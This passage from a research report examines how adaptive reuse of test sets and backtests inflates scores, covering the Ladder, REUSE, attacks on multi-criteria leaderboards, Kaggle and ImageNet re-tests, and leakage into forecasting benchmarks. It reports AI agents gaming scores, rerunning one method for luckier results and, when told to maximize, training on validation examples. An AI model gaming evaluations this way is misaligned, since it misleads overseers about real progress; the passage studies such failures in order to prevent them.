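With raw scores, the worst-case error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the Ladder can handle exponentially more candidates. The $n^2$ limit on adaptive questions doesn't apply here, because the Ladder leaves most questions unanswered. But the cube root makes the guarantee weak on small tests. Leaving out constants, the error bound for 1,000 candidates is about 24 points on 1,000 events and about 6 points on 100,000 events. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can guarantee an error below order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even when the candidates are fixed in advance.

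A version for practical use sets its own step. It publishes a new score if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference between the candidate and the current best on the same events. This rule has no proof, but it withstood a majority-vote attack on 4,000 random labels. The attacker's published score was no higher than the best score that as many random lists as the attacker submitted would reach by luck. Each new record makes the next one harder to set, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of lists.

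The lost feedback seems to matter little in an ordinary contest. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. A few places in the top ten changed, but the scores of the submissions that moved did not differ significantly.

### One bit per candidate

Bertran and colleagues reduce the test's output to one bit, which shows whether the candidate beat the best so far. The developer sets limits in advance on the number of queries and the number of improvements, and the search stops when it reaches either limit.

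Let $k$ be the limit on queries. The first candidate always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. By the $j$-th improvement, the search has learned only when the other $j-1$ improvements happened, so the number of possible messages is

$$M_j = \binom{k-1}{j-1}.$$

If the limit is seven improvements and the total failure probability is 5%, each improvement gets a failure probability of 5%/7. The description-length bound for the $j$-th improvement is then

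$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M_j \cdot 7/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

For 50 queries and 5,000 test cases, the limits are as follows.

| Improvement | Possible messages | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

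All seven limits hold at once with 95% probability. If the search had received 50 raw scores instead, the same reasoning would give a limit of about 21 points. On a test of 1,000 events, the one-bit limits would range from 5.3 to 10.5 points.

Hoeffding's inequality gives wider error limits than necessary for very accurate candidates, whose scores vary less. For one candidate that scored 94%, Bertran and colleagues replaced it with a tighter bound for yes/no outcomes, which narrowed the limits from 4.7 points in either direction to 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above.

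A one-bit result doesn't show whether a rejected model failed narrowly or badly. It also doesn't show how large an improvement was, so the search may use up its few remaining improvements on trivial gains. Bertran and colleagues nevertheless found that their agents did about as well with one bit as with full scores. The developer can still look at the full scores, provided that nothing in the search changes as a result.

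### REUSE

The one-bit Ladder keeps any candidate with a higher score, even if the gain is luck. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) presents REUSE, which accepts a change only if there is strong evidence that it is a real improvement. With probability at least 95%, every change REUSE accepts during a search is truly better than what it replaced.

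In each round, the search proposes $m$ candidates, and REUSE compares each with the current predictor on the same test events. It counts only the events that exactly one of the two predicts correctly. If the candidate is no better than the current predictor, it wins each of these events with probability at most one half. The p-value is therefore the probability of getting at least as many heads as the candidate has wins when a fair coin is tossed once per counted event.

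The difficulty is deciding how small the p-value must be. Before round $t$, if the search has had $p$ acceptances, these could have happened in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ sets of rounds, with $m$ possible winners each time. That makes $\binom{t-1}{p}m^p$ possible histories, each leading to $m$ new candidates. REUSE divides its total error allowance $\delta$ among all of them:

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\delta}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)}\cdot\frac{1}{\binom{t-1}{p}\,m^{p+1}}.$$

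The second factor cancels the number of candidates in all the histories with the same $t$ and $p$. The remaining terms, $1/t(t+1)$ and $1/(p+1)(p+2)$, each add up to 1 over all possible values, so the total chance of error is at most $\delta$. REUSE uses half of each share for the test and half to estimate the size of the gain.

The required evidence grows quickly. With eight candidates per round, a candidate that disagrees with the current predictor on 100 events has to beat it on 67 of them in the first round, and on 91 in round 200 after three acceptances. On a test of 2,000 events where the two disagree on about 10%, the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises from 2.7 points to 6.3. With 10,000 events, it rises from 1.2 points to 2.8.

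Sun and colleagues prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable for a broad class of acceptance rules. Their proof uses a search that adds a random, useless change to a small real improvement, sized so that the rule accepts the candidate only if the useless change happens to be lucky on the test. Each acceptance therefore identifies a lucky change, which lets the search repeat the majority vote using only accept and reject replies. After enough acceptances, it combines the lucky changes into a candidate with no real improvement, and a threshold that has grown too slowly will accept it.

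In their experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover from map data. Each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, and Sun and colleagues ran every acceptance rule 30 times. They counted an acceptance as false if the change brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples. The results for a test of 2,000 examples were:

| Acceptance rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True gain in accuracy |
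|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Keep a population of high scorers | 14.3 | 89 | 6.7 points |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

REUSE made no false acceptances and gained as much as the greedy rule. It had an advantage over the Bonferroni correction because it could build up a draft on separate development data before submitting it to the test, so several small gains could pass together when none would have passed alone. The way REUSE divides its error allowance probably doesn't explain why it did better, since by the twentieth round at the latest it requires a smaller p-value than the Bonferroni correction does.

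The experiment also gives little sign that feedback did much harm. The Bonferroni rule made no false acceptances either, even though it ignores feedback. Under the greedy rule, the test overstated the final gain by only 0.4 points, so most of that rule's false acceptances must have been nearly harmless. The case for REUSE rests on its guarantee, which would matter more with a stronger search.

### Many criteria weaken the protection

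Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may explain why people often reuse tests without much harm. A researcher who reacts only when a new model clearly beats the best one so far is effectively following the Ladder's rule. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection depends on a single definition of "best".

They consider a test with $d$ criteria, such as accuracy on $d$ kinds of event. After each submission, a user can choose any weighting of the criteria and ask for the best score so far under that weighting. For a fixed accuracy, the number of test events needed in the worst case is of order

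$$\log k \;\text{ for any fixed } d, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{k} \;\text{ once } d \text{ is at least a constant times } \log k.$$

Between these cases, the requirement grows exponentially with $d$. The square-root requirement is the same as for answering $k$ arbitrary adaptive questions, so with enough criteria, reporting only the best score protects no better than a general noisy mechanism.

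With a single score, candidates can beat the previous record by a margin of $\gamma$ at most $1/\gamma$ times. With $d$ criteria, a candidate can be mediocre overall and still be the best under some weighting. The number of candidates that can each take the lead in this way, by a fixed margin, grows exponentially with $d$.

The proof uses these candidates to extract information. An attacker prepares a sequence of score profiles, each of which will lead under its own weighting. To ask a question about the events, the attacker submits a candidate with the next profile, slightly raising or lowering its score on each event according to the answer for that event. The candidate still takes the lead, so its published score contains the answer. Every submission sets a record, so publishing only record scores does not withhold any answers from the attacker.

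Publishing only the winner's name doesn't help either. The attacker can submit two candidates with the same profile, one shifted by the unknown answer and the other by a known amount. The attacker learns from the winner's name which shift is larger, and can locate the answer by binary search by repeating this a few times with different known amounts.

In the router attack described in the previous section, the attacker saw a separate score for each of a benchmark's five to ten criteria. Allouah and Duchi also ran the attack on the same four benchmarks with single-score feedback, which revealed a router's overall score only when that score set a new record. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

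| Benchmark | False winners, single score | False winners, many criteria | Score gap, single score | Score gap, many criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% | 7.2 points | 10.5 points |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% | 3.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |

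The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives its 90th percentile over 250 trials.

Single-score feedback also produced many false winners, because these leaderboards published every new record, however small the margin. Requiring a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities cut the rate of false winners to 8.4% with a single score, but only to 66.8% with many criteria. Larger margins reduced the rate further but also hid some real improvements.

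These results matter for world models because a planner usually needs several kinds of prediction. A hospital's world model might forecast admissions, lengths of stay, staff absences and deliveries, and each decision depends on a different combination of these. Developers therefore want a separate score for each kind of event, and may keep one candidate for staffing and another for ordering supplies. Each of these comparisons gives the search another way to find a candidate that beats the previous best score.

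Allouah and Duchi propose a Frontier Ladder, which adds noise and stores a candidate's scores only if they beat all earlier ones by a margin under some weighting. It achieves the $\log k$ rate when there are few criteria, but the amount of data it needs still grows exponentially with their number. A simpler solution is to choose one weighting in advance and use the ordinary Ladder. If users only need to compare candidates on one criterion at a time, not on mixtures, the protection holds for many more criteria. The worst-case rate then reaches $\sqrt k$ only when the number of criteria is comparable to the number of submissions.

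### Costs and shared assumptions

The table compares the methods for $k$ candidates and an error of $\alpha$, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Method | Order of data needed | Feedback the search loses |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit Ladder, $j$ improvements | $j\log k/\alpha^2$ | The size of every gain and loss |
| Ladder | $\log k/\alpha^3$ | Scores of candidates that don't clearly beat the best |
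| Thresholdout, budget $B$ | $\sqrt{B}\log k/\alpha^2$ | Differences within the threshold, and all replies once the budget runs out |
| REUSE, $p$ acceptances, disagreement on a share $q$ of events | $q(p+1)\log k/\alpha^2$ to detect a gain of $\alpha$ | All scores, and true gains too small to detect |
| Frontier Ladder, $\alpha$ fixed | $\log k$ for few criteria, with a factor exponential in their number | Candidates without a clear lead under any weighting |

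None of these methods restricts access to the training data or a separate development set. An agent can still study its errors there in detail, which is probably why getting less feedback from the test often does little harm.

For a developer with a few thousand events, the one-bit Ladder is the most practical choice because it needs no noise and its limits are small enough to be useful. If the developer runs a 50-query search ten times, with a fresh agent each time, and keeps the best result, the limit for the seventh improvement rises only from 4.7 points to 4.9, because there are only ten times as many possible candidates. But if each agent can read the replies that earlier agents received, the ten runs count as one search with 500 queries and up to 70 improvements, and the limit rises to about 14 points.

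All these guarantees require test events that are independent and of the same kind as the events the agent will face. The developer also has to fix the budgets before the search begins. If the developer extends a search from 50 queries to 100 because the results look promising, the search has more possible histories than the calculation included.

Most importantly, the search must have no other source of information about the test. If a person reads the detailed scores and then rewrites the agent's instructions, the search gains information that the count of messages leaves out. A language model whose training data included the outcomes also gives the search uncounted information. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their bound fails in that case, and suggest using test data collected after the model's training ended.

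## How much overfitting reused tests show in practice

A majority vote among random lists can make coin flips look predictable, but nobody develops real predictors that way. Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, choosing each new model partly by how the last one scored. Checks on new data have usually found that this reuse inflates scores far less than it could in the worst case.

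### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had been reusing for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet has images in a thousand. The team repeated the original procedure for each, with the same image sources and the same instructions to the people who checked the labels. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

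Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Random variation in sampling the new images explains only about 1 point of the drop. The rest could come from overfitting to the old test or from the new images being harder.

Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. If overfitting were the main cause of the drop, newer models should have lost more, because their designers had more opportunity to tune them against the old test. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

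Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each classifier has a skill $s$, each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, and the new images are harder on average but equally varied, then every classifier should show the same value of

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}).$$

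This difference is 0.45 for both of the CIFAR-10 models above, so the same increase in difficulty explains a loss of 2.9 points for one and 11 points for the other. On ImageNet the difference rises slightly, from about 0.32 for the two weakest models to 0.36 for the best, so the newer models could have one or two points of extra overfitting.

Small choices in labelling can make a test harder. For ImageNet, the team drew three test sets from the same pool of images and varied only how many workers had to agree that an image belonged to its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the set with the least agreement, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the most.

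The experiment can't rule out overfitting that causes the same drop in accuracy for every model. Detecting that would require new images from exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions provide such data. Contestants submit predictions for a whole test set, which Kaggle usually splits at random into two parts. They see their score on the public part during the contest and their score on the private part only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

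Of these, 34 used accuracy as the score. In most of them, the average public score was within 2 points of the average private score, and it was too low about as often as too high. The five competitions with larger gaps all had unusual test sets. One did not split its data at random, another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, and three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 examples.

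The best submissions matter more because a search would select them. For two large competitions, the table compares the gaps observed among the top 10% of submissions with the limits from earlier sections.

| | Purchase prediction | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 24,532 | 24,263 |
| Public test examples | 59,657 | 3,171 |
| 95% limit for that many candidates fixed in advance | 1.1 points | 4.7 points |
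| Inflation from a majority vote on that many coin flips | 20 points | 49 points |
| Observed gap | Public score about 1 point too high | Private score slightly higher |

The contestants reacted to their scores, but the results look much more like what a fixed list of candidates would produce than what an attack would. There was still some overfitting. In most of the four largest competitions, the gaps were larger than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions, but with so many test examples even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

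Contestants also had a reason to avoid overfitting, because the private score decided who won. A developer judged on the backtest itself has no such incentive. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, ten times as many as in the 1,000-event example.

### Why the damage was mild

Bertran and colleagues summarise several proposed explanations. These are compatible with one another but lead to different predictions about when a search will overfit.

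One explanation is that the candidates are similar. Suppose two predictors of yes/no events are equally accurate and disagree on a share $q$ of $n$ events. Luck decides which of them is right on each of those events, so the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q/n}$. Two independent predictors that are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of events, so with 1,000 events the standard deviation is 2.0 percentage points. For two predictors that disagree on only 5% of events, it is 0.7 points. If this explanation is right, a search that tries very different ideas should overfit more. Recht and colleagues found that the neural networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many of their errors.

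The number of possible answers also affects how easy a test is to overfit, and yes/no forecasts should be the easiest. A random list of yes/no answers is right half the time, and in a majority vote the right answer competes with only one wrong answer. With a thousand classes, it competes with 999, and a random list gets almost every answer wrong, so its score gives little information about any particular answer.

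Another explanation is that researchers may unintentionally follow the Ladder's rule of reacting only to clear gains, as Blum and Hardt suggest, and that their latest results influence them more than those from months ago. Both habits limit how much information about the test accumulates in their models. Neither limit applies to an automated search that keeps every tiny improvement and can reread a complete log of its scores.

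The last explanation is that good methods have short descriptions. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the method they choose is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a way of preparing the data. If so, another expert should be able to rebuild it from a brief note.

### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested this prediction with AI agents, which are suitable because a new agent remembers nothing of an earlier agent's work. The eight tasks were predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying CIFAR-10 images, classifying ImageNet images, generating images, modelling language, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

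The explorer, Claude Opus, attempted each task up to several hundred times and received one overall score on a validation set after each attempt. Whenever an attempt set a new record, the team had the method condensed into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then tried to rebuild the model from that prompt and the training data.

The explorers set 41 records. With a 32-token prompt, the rebuilt model scored no more than 5% below the explorer's on 38 of them, and the result was the same with 64 tokens. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Agents that received an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the prompts conveyed what the explorers had learned. One language-modelling method had about 30 non-standard choices and still worked with a 16-token prompt, but not with 8 tokens.

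The explorers' validation scores also stayed close to their scores on separate held-out data in all eight tasks. When the explorers received only one bit per attempt, the gaps on the five classification tasks were between 0 and 1.9 points.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to cause overfitting by letting the agents see the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score no matter what. For some tasks they also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10). At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. The researchers then tried to rebuild all 102 models from 128-token prompts. They couldn't rebuild any of the 38 overfitted models to within 5% of its score, and they also failed with 6 of the other 64.

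This test is good at catching gross cheating. The agents in the second experiment mostly trained their models on the validation examples, and a short prompt can't contain those examples. A search that receives only scores overfits more subtly, and the test would often miss it. For a predictor with 70% accuracy, a 5% tolerance is 3.5 percentage points, about as much as luck adds to the top score among 100 equally good candidates tested on 1,000 events.

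A method that scored well by luck can also have a short description. Specifying one of 100,000 candidates takes 17 bits, roughly the information in a single token. Bailey and colleagues found a worthless strategy that scored well on random prices. Its settings would fit easily into 32 tokens, and a fresh agent could use them to rebuild the strategy and get the same high score on those prices. So if a fresh agent can reproduce a model's score from a short description, the model probably hasn't memorized many test events, but it may still have been chosen from many candidates because it got lucky.

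### When more searching makes the result worse

An inflated score does no harm to the choice of a predictor if the best candidate still wins. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured a more harmful effect called overtuning, in which a search replaces a good candidate with a worse one that happened to score higher. The searches were over hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training a model.

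Let $e_{\text{first}}$ be the error of the first candidate on new data, $e_{\text{final}}$ that of the final winner, and $e_{\text{best}}$ the lowest error of any candidate that led at some point during the search. Then

$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{e_{\text{final}}-e_{\text{best}}}{e_{\text{first}}-e_{\text{best}}}.$$

If the first candidate has an error of 20%, a later leader has 15% and the final winner has 16%, relative overtuning is 0.2, because the search lost 1 of the 5 percentage points it had gained. A value above 1 means the final winner is worse than the first candidate.

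Schneider and colleagues computed this for searches from seven published studies, leaving out the 38.5% of searches in which the score on new data barely improved at any point. About 60% of the rest showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended with something worse than they started with. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of searches ended up worse than they began.

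In one study with 14,400 searches, the odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 rows of data as with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the data, also reduced the odds. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off.

The same study estimated inflation directly. With 500 rows of data, 100 of them in a single validation set, the winner's accuracy after 500 trials was inflated by about 3 points for a simple linear method and 5 for a more flexible one. If the candidates had been independent and equally good, with an accuracy between 70% and 90%, the expected inflation would have been 9 to 14 points. Similarities between the candidates and real differences in their skill probably explain most of the gap. The researchers also retrained each winner on all 500 rows before testing it, which may have hidden some of the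 inflation.

Learning from earlier scores did little harm. HEBO, an optimizer that uses past scores to choose the next settings, had 9% higher odds of overtuning than random search, but when overtuning occurred, the loss was about 26% smaller. The settings it selected also did slightly better on new data. However, HEBO can only adjust the settings of existing learning methods and can't write an exception for one group of events, as an agent that writes code can.

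### AI researchers on benchmarks they had not optimized

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on AI agents that do safety research at Anthropic. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. They saw their scores but never the test questions.

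The top method also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The team notes that the winning scores are biased upwards, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. In 26 cases, agents tried to exploit that noise by running the same method again, hoping for a luckier score, and one rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The results were much worse when a team of agents optimized only one benchmark. For prompt injection, where a model follows malicious instructions hidden in its input, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On one other benchmark for the same behaviour it widened the gap by 11.9%, and on another it closed only 2.0%. Three more teams each optimized one of three benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. Their winning methods improved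 on the benchmark they had optimized, but their average score on the others hardly changed.

The agents had found methods that worked on one benchmark's style of question, which is different from overfitting to chance features of particular test questions. Ten thousand more questions in the same style would probably have given the same misleading result. A world model can fail in the same way if every event in its backtest comes from one hospital or one kind of market.

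### Weak signals and small samples

These studies mostly concern tasks where models differ widely in accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 56.5% for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, to 82.9% for the best model that Recht and colleagues tested. A few points of inflation could not hide a gain that large. But in many forecasting problems, a good predictor can gain only a few points.

The Bitcoin study by Kvasiuk and colleagues is a typical case. In one experiment, Claude Code proposed 200 changes to the inputs of a model that predicts the price change over the next ten minutes. The best version's forecasts had a correlation of 0.097 with the actual price changes in the 2025 test data. If forecasts and price changes were jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the forecast would get the direction right with probability

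$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

which is 53.1% here. On 1,000 events, the best of 1,000 worthless predictors would be right about 55.1% of the time. It would therefore look better than a predictor with a real and useful signal.

Kvasiuk and colleagues had far more data. The year 2024 contains about 52,700 separate ten-minute intervals, and with that many events luck would add only about 0.6 points to the best of 200 independent predictors. The correlation fell only slightly, from 0.105 in 2024 to 0.097 in 2025. Markets can thus behave like ImageNet when the backtest has enough events.

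Few backtests have many independent events. Five years of daily prices give about 1,260 events, and weekly forecasts give 52 a year. Forecasting hospital admissions for fifty states produces fifty times as many numbers, but they are not independent because a single flu season affects them all. The Kaggle competition with 4,000 recordings from seven people had the same problem, and it was one of the five outliers.

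AI searches also differ from the searches in the historical record because an AI search can use all its earlier results to write the next candidate. A popular Kaggle competition may receive 35,000 submissions, more than most AI searches make, but they come from many separate teams. The evidence that AI searches overfit only mildly comes mainly from Bertran and colleagues, who used at least 5,000 validation examples for every task in their main experiment. Gallego's experiment with graphics programs, where many gains disappeared in new settings, shows that the result does not hold for every kind of task.

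### What trading strategies lose after discovery

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, by McLean and Pontiff, follows 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict stock returns and measures how well they predicted returns in later data. Portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less between the end of the original data and publication than in the original data, and 58% less after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of searching the old data. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

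Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared about 200 published predictors with predictors found by a mechanical search. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts and selected those with a t-ratio above 2 in the same years that the published studies used. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return, and those found by search kept 51%.

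A blind search through 29,000 candidates found many strategies that still made money afterwards, so a large number of trials doesn't prove that the results are worthless. Economic reasoning and peer review added very little, which weakens the case for accepting less evidence when a language model proposes strategies that sound sensible. The published research dates from 1973 to 2016, and the comparison may differ for newer methods.

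Luck also explains only part of the decline. Returns inflated by luck should fall as soon as the new data begin. But Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann found that for the 20 groups of ratios that had worked best from 1963 to 1980, returns did not fall on average between 1981 and 2004. After 2004 they dropped to about 40% of their original level. The delay of more than twenty years suggests that the market changed, perhaps because information became cheaper and more investors used the same ideas.

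The Bitcoin searches also show why a decline is hard to interpret without a comparison. The table uses profit per day because the 2025 test covered 283 days and the 2024 backtest covered 366.

| Strategies | Share of the original return or profit that remained |
|---|---|
| 97 published predictors, before publication | 74% |
| The same predictors, after publication | 42% |
| About 200 published predictors, after the original data | 53% |
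| Predictors mined from 29,000 ratios, after the same data | 51% |
| Bitcoin: original strategy, no search | 73% |
| Bitcoin: best of 200 changes by Claude Code | 75% |
| Bitcoin: forecast inputs and trading rules evolved together | 51% |

The original Bitcoin strategy's daily profit fell by about a quarter in 2025. The search had not selected that strategy, so 2025 was a less profitable year for this kind of trading. Daily profit fell by no more than that for the strategy from Claude Code, but by about half for the jointly evolved strategy. Overfitting may explain the extra decline.

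The figures for stocks are averages over every predictor that met a fairly low standard. An agent usually acts on the single best candidate, whose score depends more on luck. McLean and Pontiff found that returns fell further after publication for the predictors that had looked best in the original data. The best candidate in Gençay's main search did even worse, keeping only about a tenth of its Sharpe ratio.

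## Leaked outcomes, a changing world and the need for new data

Even a predictor that a developer chose in advance and tested only once can get a misleading score. Past events often carry less information than their number suggests, conditions may have changed since, and the predictor may have had access to the outcomes. Corrections for the number of trials don't address any of these problems.

### Events that share causes

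Suppose the 1,000 test events are weekly forecasts of whether admissions will rise at each of 50 hospitals, over 20 weeks. An unexpected wave of flu can make a predictor wrong about most of the hospitals in the same week. Let $v$ be the variance of a single result $c_i$, which is 0.21 for a predictor with 70% accuracy. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two results from the same week, and treat different weeks as independent. With $m$ hospitals, each of the $n$ results is correlated with $m-1$ others, so the variance of the score is

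$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(nv + n(m-1)\rho v\Big) = \frac{v}{n}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big).$$

A score based on $n$ independent events would have variance $v/n$. The correlated events are therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, a number that statisticians call the effective sample size.

If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 1,000 forecasts are equivalent to about 169 independent events (1,000/5.9). The standard error rises from 1.45 points to 3.5. If the candidates' errors are still independent of one another, the expected inflation for the best of 1,000 rises from 4.7 points to about 11.

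Adding hospitals would hardly help, because with 20 weeks and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can't exceed 20/0.1 = 200, however many hospitals report. Doubling the number of weeks would double that limit.

Events can also overlap in time. A trader who forecasts the next 30 days' return every day for 1,000 days gets 1,000 results, but neighbouring results share 29 of their 30 days. If daily returns are independent, the average of those 1,000 returns is about as precise as the average of 33 non-overlapping ones.

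A search can also choose the wrong predictor when many outcomes share a cause. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of questions about 2025 that a forecaster answers before the 2024 US presidential election. Suppose the election is a coin toss, and each of many policy questions has an 80% chance of "yes" if one party wins and 20% if the other does. The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so lower is better. A predictor that treats the election as a coin toss answers 50% every time and scores 0.25. A predictor that assumes one party will win answers 80% or 20%, and scores about 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses, an average of 0.34.

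A search that includes some predictors favoring each party will always find one that scores 0.16 and select it over the calibrated one. Adding ten thousand questions about the same year would only make this wrong choice look more certain. Paleka and colleagues recommend backtesting on several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single election or pandemic affects them all.

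### When conditions change

A backtest may measure past accuracy correctly and still be wrong about the future. Its error has two parts:

$$\hat R_n - R_{\text{future}} = (\hat R_n - R_{\text{past}}) + (R_{\text{past}} - R_{\text{future}}).$$

Adding events reduces the first part but not the second, which can grow if the added events come from further back in time.

Suppose a developer gets 250 independent events a year, and a predictor's true accuracy falls by one percentage point a year. With $y$ years of data, the average event is $y/2$ years old, so the score is about $y/2$ points too high. The mean squared error is then

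$$\frac{0.21}{250\,y} + \Big(\frac{0.01\,y}{2}\Big)^2,$$

which is smallest at about 2.6 years, where the typical error is 2.2 points. Ten years of data would give a standard error of only 0.9 points, but the score would be 5 points too high. In practice, the developer doesn't know the rate of change, and it is rarely steady.

### How outcomes leak into a backtest

Outcomes leak most directly through the inputs. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, an American energy company that in 2002 drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a predictor that uses the revised ones in a backtest of 1999 has information that no trader had then. A small leak looks like skill, whereas a Sharpe ratio of 35, like that of the predictor Gençay planted, would raise suspicion.

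A developer can block this route by restricting what a candidate can do. In Gençay's system, a strategy can use only current and past data, and it enters its position the day after the data that prompted it. The system also selects the shares available on each date by how heavily investors had traded them up to then, because a list of today's large companies would leave out those that failed.

Leakage can also come from the choice of questions. In 2021, it was uncertain whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. But if the question appears in a 2025 backtest that contains only resolved questions, the answer must be "no", because "yes" could not have been confirmed until she turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a forecaster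 who knew they had already resolved.

Questions that people write afterwards from news reports have a similar problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such dataset, Paleka and colleagues' simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes/no questions correctly by exploiting patterns like this. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the developer could have verified the answer by the date of the backtest, whichever answer turned out to be correct.

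Outcomes can also leak through search tools. Many AI forecasters read news articles before answering, and developers of backtests often use a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, collecting roughly 100 pages per question.

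| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with a page that strongly suggested the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with a page that stated the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. A missile-test database from 2017 passed the 2021 date filter but listed launches up to 2023. In other cases the article was old but a sidebar linked to recent news. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by not mentioning an event, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 without a war.

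A language model judged the pages, and its ratings exactly matched those of human readers for 76% of a sample. To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. When the same model forecast the outcomes, its Brier score was 0.24 without pages, 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked heavily. So nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks. But these questions are an extreme group, and the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

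Removing every page with later information doesn't fully prevent leaks, because today's search engine still ranks the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for dates before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Searching over many candidates makes leakage worse because the search favors candidates that benefit from it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 equally skilled candidates gain 5 percentage points of accuracy from a leak. On 1,000 events, the best of those ten appears about 77% accurate and the best of the other 990 about 74.7%. The search will nearly always return one of the ten.

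### Language models that already know the outcomes

A language model may have learned the outcomes of the test events in training, and no filter on its inputs can undo that. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models could recall exact values of economic and financial data from before their training cutoff, but none from after it. Telling the models to respect a historical date didn't stop them from using what they remembered, and neither did hiding names and dates, since the models worked these out from a little context.

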